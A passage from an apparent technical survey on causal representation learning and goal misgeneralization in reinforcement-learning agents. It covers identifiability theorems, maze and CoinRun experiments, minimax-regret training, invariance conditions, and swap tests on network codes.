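Real images are rarely polynomial functions of their underlying factors. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for general smooth functions, fixing each factor at many different values identifies it approximately, up to an elementwise transformation. They tested this on images of two balls whose four coordinates were the factors. When the second ball's position depended linearly on the first's, MCC rose from 0.43 with one fixed value per coordinate to 0.84 with five, then levelled off.

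*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the polynomial assumption. Its interventions are *perfect*, meaning they cut a factor off from all its usual causes, although the factor's value may still vary at random. In Pong, moving the opponent's paddle without regard to the ball would be a perfect intervention, while making the paddle follow the ball more slowly would be an imperfect one.

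For two factors, they need ordinary data, one perfect intervention on each factor, and a "genericity" condition, which rules out coincidences that would let a wrong set of factors fit the data. For more factors, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each, and the learner must know which datasets belong together. The table lists the results of both papers.

| Interventions on the environment | Observations as a function of factors | Remaining ambiguity |
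|---|---|---|
| Each factor fixed at one value | Polynomial | Order, scale and shift |
| Each factor fixed at many values | Smooth and invertible | Order and elementwise changes, approximately |
| Imperfect, but the factor's range no longer depends on its causes | Polynomial | Some codes may blend several factors |
| Two factors, one perfect intervention on each | Smooth and invertible | Order and elementwise changes |
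| Any number of factors, two perfect interventions on each | Smooth and invertible | Order and elementwise changes |

The last two results also recover the causal graph. They assume that the number of factors is known, that no factor indirectly causes itself, and that every combination of values can occur. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data alone cannot reduce the remaining ambiguity. They describe the targets of the interventions as unknown, but *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that this is less of an achievement than it sounds, because knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a relabelling of the factors.

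Stronger assumptions about the factors can replace some of these requirements. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) assumes that the factors influence one another linearly and identifies them up to reordering and rescaling. With imperfect interventions, it still recovers the factors' causal order.

Reordering the variables or transforming each one separately does not hinder mask search, but blending them does, as the rotated variables showed. All but one of the results in the table therefore provide the unblended codes that the search needs.

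### Setting the initial state

Mask search needs an expert who answers questions or an environment that gives rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither, but they must be able to choose how each demonstration starts. They set the starting state at random and let the expert act. For each code, they look for a variable of the true state that is statistically related both to the code at the first step and to one of the expert's next few actions. If they find none, they hide the code.

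The first step matters because variables at later steps share a past, so nearly all of them are correlated. At the first step, the only shared influence is whatever normally sets up the scene, and choosing the state by hand removes that influence. A brake light that reflects an earlier action is then unrelated to the chosen state, so the procedure hides it.

With unlimited demonstrations, the procedure almost surely never hides a code that the expert uses. The proof makes four assumptions:

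1. The causal relations stay the same over time.
2. The expert uses only observations that derive from the true state.
3. The expert reacts within a known number of steps.
4. The probabilities involved change smoothly, without sudden jumps.

The starting states must also cover every possible value. Even then, the guarantee does not rule out keeping a code that the expert ignores. For example, a pedestrian's shadow and the expert's braking both depend on where the pedestrian is, so the shadow would pass the test even if the expert never looked at it.

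Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks with the previous action drawn in a corner of the image. In the first, balancing a pole on a cart, the procedure hid only the code for the previous action, and the policy did about as well as one trained with that corner covered by hand. In the second, which used a two-jointed arm, the policy did clearly better than plain behavioural cloning but worse than one trained with the corner covered. They think this was because the encoder had not fully separated the variables.

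### Training on where the expert looks

A person's gaze gives another clue to the causes of their actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. During training, the researchers penalized the encoder for being active in parts of the image where the person had not looked, or inactive where the person had. The trained policy does not need gaze data.

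Their formal argument assumes that the correlates do not affect where the expert looks and that the codes can be calculated from the gaze alone. A policy with such codes could not respond to the correlates, but it also could not drive well, because the driver's gaze can show, for example, that they looked at the traffic light but not whether it was red. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice and that people sometimes look at distractions, so the guarantee does not cover the policies they trained.

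Across 15 games, the gaze penalty improved scores over behavioural cloning by 13.0% on average. When the screen also showed the previous action as a digit, the average improvement was 27.1%, which is consistent with the penalty reducing reliance on that digit. The results ranged from a 66% gain in *DemonAttack* to no gain in *RoadRunner*. The method does not address the copycat problem in sequences of observations, where the previous action has no location on the screen for a person to ignore.

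Designers can also change the demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a certain background colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. A competing method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause.

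## Maze agents: how training decides which variable is pursued

The book-pulling robot improved when researchers rebalanced its training data, so it would be useful to predict from an agent's training which variable it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026) tried to do this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents that move through small mazes towards coloured shapes.

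### Offering agents a choice

Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees it as an image. In the simplest training setup, the maze contains one goal object whose colour and shape never change, such as a red cross. The agent earns 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps. The goal's colour and shape always occur together in training, as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun, so an agent that always reaches the red cross might be pursuing red things, crosses or any object.

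Brown and Young trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They continued training copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced 96 more. Training for the other 190 agents included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The 24 test objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, formed 276 possible pairs. At 100 episodes per pair, this comes to about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

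Nothing in the training rewarded consistent choices between such pairs. To check for consistency anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, and assumed that

$$P(\text{A over B})=\sigma\big(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so most of the choices fit a single ranking.

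### Which feature wins

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how strongly an agent pursues that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were black too.

The rule had exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses much more than red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond pursued red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour and shape were perfectly correlated in both agents' training, so the data favoured neither feature. The difference came from *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

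An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had the opposite result. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Image networks often follow shape, but this result shows that an agent may not.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn correlates that are easier to detect than the intended variable or that give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

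### What a choice test adds to a score

A choice test can show which variable an agent pursues. If the red-cross agent keeps choosing a blue cross over a red diamond, shape outweighs colour in that choice. Swapping the labels "colour" and "shape" in the records would reverse this conclusion, whereas swapping the names of two factors leaves MIG, modularity, DCI and MCC unchanged. The test also covers the encoder and the head together, so experimenters don't have to decide which layer to examine.

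However, the test can only compare features that the experimenters vary. Each object fits in a 16-by-16-pixel square, and an agent that appears to pursue crosses might be following diagonal strokes. Separating these explanations would require more test objects. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one type of network, so another run might rank the features differently.

### Goals from earlier training

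An agent's earlier goals still affected its choices after it learned a new one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross continued to pursue blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross pursued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. Following red already led it to the new goal, so training did little to teach it the shape.

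#### A model with ten hidden numbers

Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It predicts an agent's choices from its training history, without examining the agent. The networks have 4.8 million parameters, but the model represents each agent with a list w of ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
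2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, v = φ · Sw. The *saliency matrix* S is the same for all agents. It controls how quickly they learn to value each feature and how far this affects their value for other features.
3. Convert values into choices. In a maze with two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to $e^{v_1}$, $e^{v_2}$ and 1.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps that increase

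$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),$$

where p is the chance of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) is highest when p is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.

5. If there is a second stage, start it from the w that the first stage produced.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and one starting value to the agents' recorded choices, for a total of 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents.

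With no distractor, a training stage raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ and then stops. Let g be the goal's feature list, f the list for any other object or single feature, and $v_g$ the goal's value before the stage. Writing K for $SS^\top$, the value of f changes by

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\Big)\,\frac{f\cdot Kg}{g\cdot Kg}.$$

K measures how similar two features are for the purposes of learning. Its fitted entries are 4.52 for red with itself, 8.88 for cross with itself and −0.41 for red with cross. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red a share of (4.52 − 0.41)/12.57, or 0.33, of the goal's final value, and the cross shape gets the other 0.67.

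The table repeats the calculation for an agent that first trains on a red diamond. Values are fractions of 1/τ.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After the red-diamond stage, a red cross has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. The second stage adds the remaining 0.58, one third to red and two thirds to the cross shape. The fitted model starts the values below zero, which makes the contrast larger.

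The agents in the first and last rows finish training on the same kind of maze and value the red cross equally, but one mainly pursues crosses and the other mainly pursues red objects. This matches what Brown and Young observed in the trained agents. The last stage of training alone would therefore not be enough to predict the difference.

#### How well the model predicts

The next table compares the model with simpler versions. The loss is the average *KL divergence* between predicted and observed choices, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they match. Brown and Young calculated it on agents they had left out when fitting the model. The accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model predicted the more popular object, and it includes the agents used for fitting.

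| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 78.6% |
| Features do not affect one another | 0.179 | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 71.7% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | none |

The version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters less on average, but it had a strong effect when two goals shared a feature.

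Brown and Young also report an accuracy of 87.7% for the full model when "neither" counts as a possible outcome. Including this outcome cannot change which object the model ranks higher, so the 87.7% and 79.0% figures probably exclude different near-ties. The 79.0% is more comparable to the 89.73% for scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Knowing an agent's training history is therefore quite informative, but less so than observing its choices.

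In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, but it might fail for goals that depend on combinations, such as "the key that fits this chest".

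#### What a distractor changes

A distractor can separate the goal's features during training. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus sign. At some point in training, the agent reaches the goal in 50% of episodes, the distractor in 40% and neither in 10%. Before S rescales and mixes the features, the model's update is proportional to

$$(1-0.5)\,\varphi_{\text{goal}}-0.4\,\varphi_{\text{distractor}}.$$

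The cross shape gains 0.5, the plus shape loses 0.4, and red gains only 0.1 because both objects are red. Without the distractor, red and the cross shape would gain equally. The agent can learn from mazes like this one that colour does not identify the goal.

### How many levels must separate the variables

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with randomly placed coins in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 11% of levels to find out how much variation the agents need. Going from 0% to 2% brought the biggest improvement, and higher shares helped further.

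An agent that ignores the coin can still get it on some levels where it has been moved, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did for 59% of moved coins. If 2% of training levels have moved coins, such an agent would lose at most about 0.8% of the available reward. PPO still learned to pursue the coin from this small difference.

Even when Shah and colleagues placed coins at random within only the rightmost 20% of each training level, the resulting agent also found coins in the rest of the level.

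Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. The agents still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

### Giving rare levels more weight

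*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares the intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than the maximum reward for the intended goal. A level with the cheese in the corner does not separate them. The paper explains why separating levels may have little effect when they are rare, and proposes a way to give them more weight.

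Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. An agent that always finds the cheese averages 1, and one that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, training could produce either agent.

Their first theorem generalises this example. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a level counts as separating only if some proxy-optimal policy loses more than C there. A share α of levels are separating in training, and a share β after deployment. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average and α is at most ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible intended reward.

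The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy. The CoinRun agents mostly learned to pursue the coin, although they had little incentive to do so.

#### Regret instead of average reward

The proposed remedy replaces average reward with *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the policy earns there. For a policy π on level θ, with V as its expected reward, this is

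$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Training then becomes a contest. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ that gives the policy the most regret, and the policy learns to make this worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on separating levels. The adversary would therefore choose only separating levels, however rare they were in the original data, and the agent's average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1.

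An adversary that minimised reward could get stuck on levels where the cheese is behind a solid wall. Every policy, even the best one, earns 0 reward on those levels, so regret is also 0.

By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns an intended reward within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of levels from the same space. If the policy can see the whole level, this holds because some policy is optimal on every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level.

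If the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can produce separating levels and that the reward is correct on them. The designers do not need to know the proxy in advance, label any factors or examine the network's codes.

#### What happened in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-based maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. They also trained some agents without separating levels and others only on them. The table shows roughly how many separating levels ordinary training needed to produce the intended behaviour.

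| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish that usually holds it | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these games.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two approximations of the minimax method. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels with high regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes edited copies of these levels. With the corner as the proxy, both methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were separating levels.

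Calculating regret requires the best possible reward on a level, which is usually unknown. The researchers estimated this as the highest reward the agent had earned there. Suppose an agent could earn 1 on a level but has never earned more than 0.3. If it averages 0.3, its estimated regret is 0, and the adversary will ignore the level even though the true regret is 0.7.

This problem was serious in the keys-and-chests game, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers instead calculated the best possible reward with a separate algorithm, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even when only 0.001% of levels were separating levels. That calculation is feasible in a small maze but would be much harder in most other environments.

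Without any separating levels, the standard versions of both methods failed because they had nothing to select. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### Which variables the data separates

The share of levels that separate variables does not show which variables they separate. Moving the cheese in some levels, for example, cannot separate it from a patch of colour that always moves with it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the available data can separate a stable predictor from all its correlates.

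The task is to predict a quantity Y from several variables X. The data is divided into several *environments*, groups that follow different rules, such as batches of levels with different placements. The variables have a stable part, whose relation to Y is the same in every environment, and a *spurious* part, whose relation to Y can change.

Their theory assumes that, in each environment, X and Y are jointly Gaussian and Y is a linear function of the stable part plus Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the stable part has the same distribution in every environment. These results are about which variables can be identified from labelled data, so a policy trained on the same data may still use other variables.

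#### The invariance gap

Let V be a candidate for the stable part, such as a single variable or a linear blend, and let $X_V$ be the data that it retains. The *invariance gap* measures how much the prediction of Y from $X_V$ changes between environments e and e′:

$$\mathcal I(V)=\max_{e\neq e'}\;\mathbb E\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_e(Y\mid X_V)\,\big\|\,P_{e'}(Y\mid X_V)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The true stable part has a gap of zero by definition. By the uniqueness theorem, this criterion identifies the stable part exactly when no other candidate of the same dimension also has a gap of zero. This nearly restates the definition, so the harder question is which environments make the zero unique.

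#### A two-variable example

Let A be the coin's position, measured from the middle of the level, and let Y be the place where the agent receives its reward, equal to A plus noise. Let B be the wall's position. In environment 1 the wall tends to be on the same side as the reward, and in environment 2 it tends to be on the opposite side:

$$Y=A+\text{noise},\qquad B_1=Y+\text{noise},\qquad B_2=-Y+\text{noise}.$$

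A and all the noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The best prediction of Y from the coin's position is A in both environments, with the same uncertainty, so the gap for A is 0. From the wall's position, the best prediction is ⅔B in environment 1 and −⅔B in environment 2, and the remaining variance is ⅔ in both. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

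$$\frac{\big(\tfrac43 B\big)^2}{2\cdot\tfrac23}=\tfrac43B^2.$$

B² averages 3, so the gap for the wall is 4 nats, or about 5.8 bits.

Blends also have to fail for the coin to be unique. Take the blend cA + sB, with c² + s² = 1. The best prediction multiplies it by

$$\frac{c+2s}{1+2cs+2s^2}\ \text{ in environment 1 and }\ \frac{c-2s}{1-2cs+2s^2}\ \text{ in environment 2.}$$

For an equal blend, these are 0.71 and −0.71. Setting the two expressions equal gives 12s³ = 0, so they match only if s = 0, meaning the blend contains none of the wall's position. The gap therefore identifies the coin.

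If the wall followed the rule for environment 1 in both groups, the groups would have identical distributions, so every candidate would have a gap of zero and more data would not help. The same is true of CoinRun's ordinary training levels.

#### The rank condition

With several spurious variables, let $\mu_e$ be the list of numbers that multiply Y to produce them in environment e. In the example, $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=-1$. Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between environments in a matrix:

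$$F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top$$

The *rank* of F is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals the number of spurious variables, the stable part is identifiable, except in rare cases where changes cancel out exactly. The proof also assumes that the stable variables and the noise in the spurious ones are independent with variance 1. In the example, F is the single number 2² = 4, so its rank is 1, which equals the number of spurious variables.

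Adding a colour patch that follows the same rule as the wall, with its own noise, gives two spurious variables. But the lists are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so F still has rank 1. Subtracting the patch's position from the wall's leaves only noise, which is equally useless for predicting Y in both environments. This difference has a gap of zero, so the coin is no longer the only candidate. A third environment with the wall on the reward's side and the patch on the opposite side has the list (1, −1) and raises the rank to 2.

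This condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious variables. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments can be enough if the problem has more structure.

#### Different data or more data

The environments also have to differ enough. When they differ in every spurious direction, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the size of the differences. If the differences are half as large, four times as many samples are needed.

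Even with enough samples, finding the stable part can be slow. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find it from a manageable number of samples, but any fast method that could do the same would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

They also tested image classifiers on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are correlated with the labels. With ordinary training on environments that had the same correlation, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 54%. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed to find stable predictors, raised this to 61%. Ordinary training on environments that differed raised it to 76%, and combining the two changes raised it to 84%.

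## Navigation networks: changing codes and watching the actions

Even if training data separates the intended variable from every correlate, the trained policy may still use a correlate. One way to check is to change something inside the network and watch what the agent does. Researchers have done this with agents that navigate small grids and mazes by changing either whole groups of neurons or individual codes.

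### Two meanings of modularity

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is high when each code carries information about only one factor. A network has *structural modularity* if its neurons form groups, called modules, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

A network can have modular structure without modular codes, and vice versa. Suppose one module computes the sum of the coin's and the wall's horizontal positions, another computes the sum of their vertical positions, and nothing connects the two modules. The structure is perfectly modular, but each code blends two of the four factors, so the modularity score is only 0.67 even if the factors are independent. An encoder can also have a separate code for every factor even though all its neurons are densely connected.

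### Modules for each direction of movement

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policies to develop structural modules and then tested what each module did. They used PPO in three grid worlds. In one, the agent must reach the correct key out of two on a 4-by-4 grid. In the others, it must reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The agents received the objects' coordinates instead of images.

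To encourage modules, the researchers gave each neuron a position on a plane and penalized long connections:

$$L=\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-0.95)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons i and j, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbouring layers are 1 unit apart, so the bracket multiplies the weight of a straight connection by 0.05 and that of the longest diagonal by 0.46. Because of the logarithm, one strong connection adds a smaller penalty than two weaker ones with the same total weight. During training, the most strongly connected neurons also swapped places within their layer whenever this lowered the penalty.

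As λ increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. At the λ where modules emerged, reward was 0.8% lower in the key task and about 12% lower in the obstacle tasks.

To detect the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started from the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the grouping of neurons with the highest

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\delta_{ij}.$$

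$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two neurons, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron i's connections, m is the total for the network, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the strength expected by chance. This formula tends to split modules in layered networks, where neurons connect only to the next layer. The researchers therefore merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two quantities: the share of connection weight inside the groups, and the agreement with another grouping based on which neurons' activity was correlated.

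They then changed the weights of one module at a time and ran 10,000 episodes. Setting every weight to −50 was meant to disable the module, and reversing the signs was meant to make it act wrongly. The table shows the results for one network trained on the key task.

| Change to the network | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| First module set to −50 | 2% | 98% | 35% |
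| Second module set to −50 | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| First module's signs reversed | 99% | 1% | 14% |
| Second module's signs reversed | 1% | 99% | 8% |

The first module controls vertical movement and the second controls horizontal movement. When its signs were reversed, the first module still moved the agent up and down, but almost never to the correct key. Before the reversal, vertical moves succeeded 37 times as often as they failed; afterward, they failed 103 times as often as they succeeded.

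None of these tests distinguishes an intended variable from a correlate. An agent that heads for a coin and an agent that heads for a wall both need a module for horizontal movement, so disabling it would stop them both.

The researchers came closer in Pong, where the agent moves along only one axis and the network formed a single module. The penalty removed most of the connections but left strong ones from the opponent's paddle, which matches the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found. Soligo and colleagues then removed the opponent's position from the inputs and trained new policies, some of which still won every game. But they did not move the opponent's paddle independently of the ball to see how the original policy reacted, and a strong connection, like an importance map, does not show what the policy uses the input for.

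### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. Both the cheese's location (the intended variable) and the top right corner (its correlate) affected the agent's behaviour.

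The researchers placed the cheese elsewhere and looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Whether it did could be predicted with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were short. So which variable this policy follows may depend on the maze.

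About halfway through the network, the codes form 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

#### Replacing the channels

To test whether the rest of the network used these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The cheese's location therefore matters, but the channels must also carry something else that affects the agent's choices.

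In a second, less favourable comparison, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes and also replaced 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing the cheese channels still had about 70% of its effect when the cheese was in the same place. The average probably understates the channels' role at decision squares, because on many other squares the best move is the same wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

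#### Redirecting the agent

The researchers also edited the codes by hand. They set one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5, choosing its position within one channel to match a target square, and the agent often went to that part of the maze.

To measure how reliably these edits steered the agent, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the probability of each correct step along the shortest path to the target. The geometric mean of these probabilities, averaged over all target squares in 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had the same probability, the agent would follow a ten-step shortest path to the end 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11, though it could still reach the target by a detour. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach, and placing real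 cheese on the target worked better than any edit.

The experiments on the correlate were less conclusive. The researchers calculated how the codes changed when the top right of the maze extended further up. Adding this difference to the codes in other runs made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. By contrast, subtracting the difference between codes with and without cheese often made the agent ignore the cheese, while adding that difference had no effect.

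#### What the edits add to a score

A disentanglement score could have detected that some channels track the cheese's location, but not that the later layers use them. MIG would probably be low because 11 channels encode the same location, even though the agent's behaviour depended on those channels.

### The swap test

Replacing the cheese channels is an example of an *interchange intervention*, which takes part of a network's internal state from one input and inserts it while the network processes another. For the coin and the wall, the procedure is:

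1. Choose two states, o and o′, that differ only in the coin's position. For example, the wall is on the right in both, and the coin is on the right in o and on the left in o′.
2. Run the encoder on both states and record the codes.
3. Take the code $c_j$ that is supposed to represent the coin. Replace its value in o with its value in o′, keep all the other codes, and let the head compute the action:

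$$\tilde a=h\big(c_j(o'),\,c_{\text{rest}}(o)\big)$$

4. Compare this action with the prediction. If the policy follows the coin through this code, the agent should now go left.
5. Repeat the test for the wall, with two states that differ only in the wall's position and the code that is supposed to represent the wall.

With encoder 3, which has perfect codes for both factors, the swap test distinguishes the head that reads the coin's code from the head that reads the wall's code. Both heads start from a level with the coin and the wall on the right.

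| Code replaced | Head that reads the coin's code | Head that reads the wall's code |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, from a level with the coin on the left | goes left | goes right |
| Wall, from a level with the wall on the left | goes right | goes left |

The states must differ in only one variable. If o and o′ were ordinary training levels, the wall would change sides along with the coin. If an analyst then swapped a code that represents the wall, believing it represented the coin, the head that uses this code would output a left turn, the action predicted for an agent that follows the coin.

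It also helps to move the coin in the environment and let the network recompute everything. If moving the coin changes the action but swapping the code doesn't, the head must be getting the coin's position from another code. Swaps between states with the same coin position show how much of the effect comes from other information in the code, as they did in the cheese experiment.

### High scores and selective edits

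The swap test is easiest to interpret if changing one code affects only one variable in the rest of the network. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high disentanglement score guarantees this in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

They generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew each one's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They could also correlate two of these properties, for instance by including more science sentences with a positive sentiment. They trained *sparse autoencoders* on about 382,000 of these sentences. Sparse autoencoders convert a model's internal activity into a long list of codes, called features, of which only a few are active at a time.

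The features scored high on DCI's disentanglement measure (D), on informativeness and on explicitness. Completeness was low because each property was spread over several features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. The researchers therefore expected that changing a feature would sometimes fail to affect its own property but would rarely affect others.

They took the feature most correlated with each value of a property, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure what changed. *Selectivity* is the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all other properties. The table shows the averages for three types of autoencoder at two levels of correlation between properties. The "top-K" type keeps only the most active features, and the "difference"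 type learns from pairs of sentences.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Difference | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect would be a little under half the intended effect, which is still far from selective.

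Each feature affected several properties by itself, not through interactions with other features. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Some of the side effects may have come from the size of the edit, since five times the highest normal value is extreme. The models were also not policies, and the researchers measured the effects with a probe, not from the text the models produced. But the result is direct evidence that codes can be well separated according to D and still be hard to change separately.

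### Edits outside the normal range

The head learned to respond to codes that occur in training. If an edit produces codes that never occur naturally, the head's response may reveal little about how the policy normally works.

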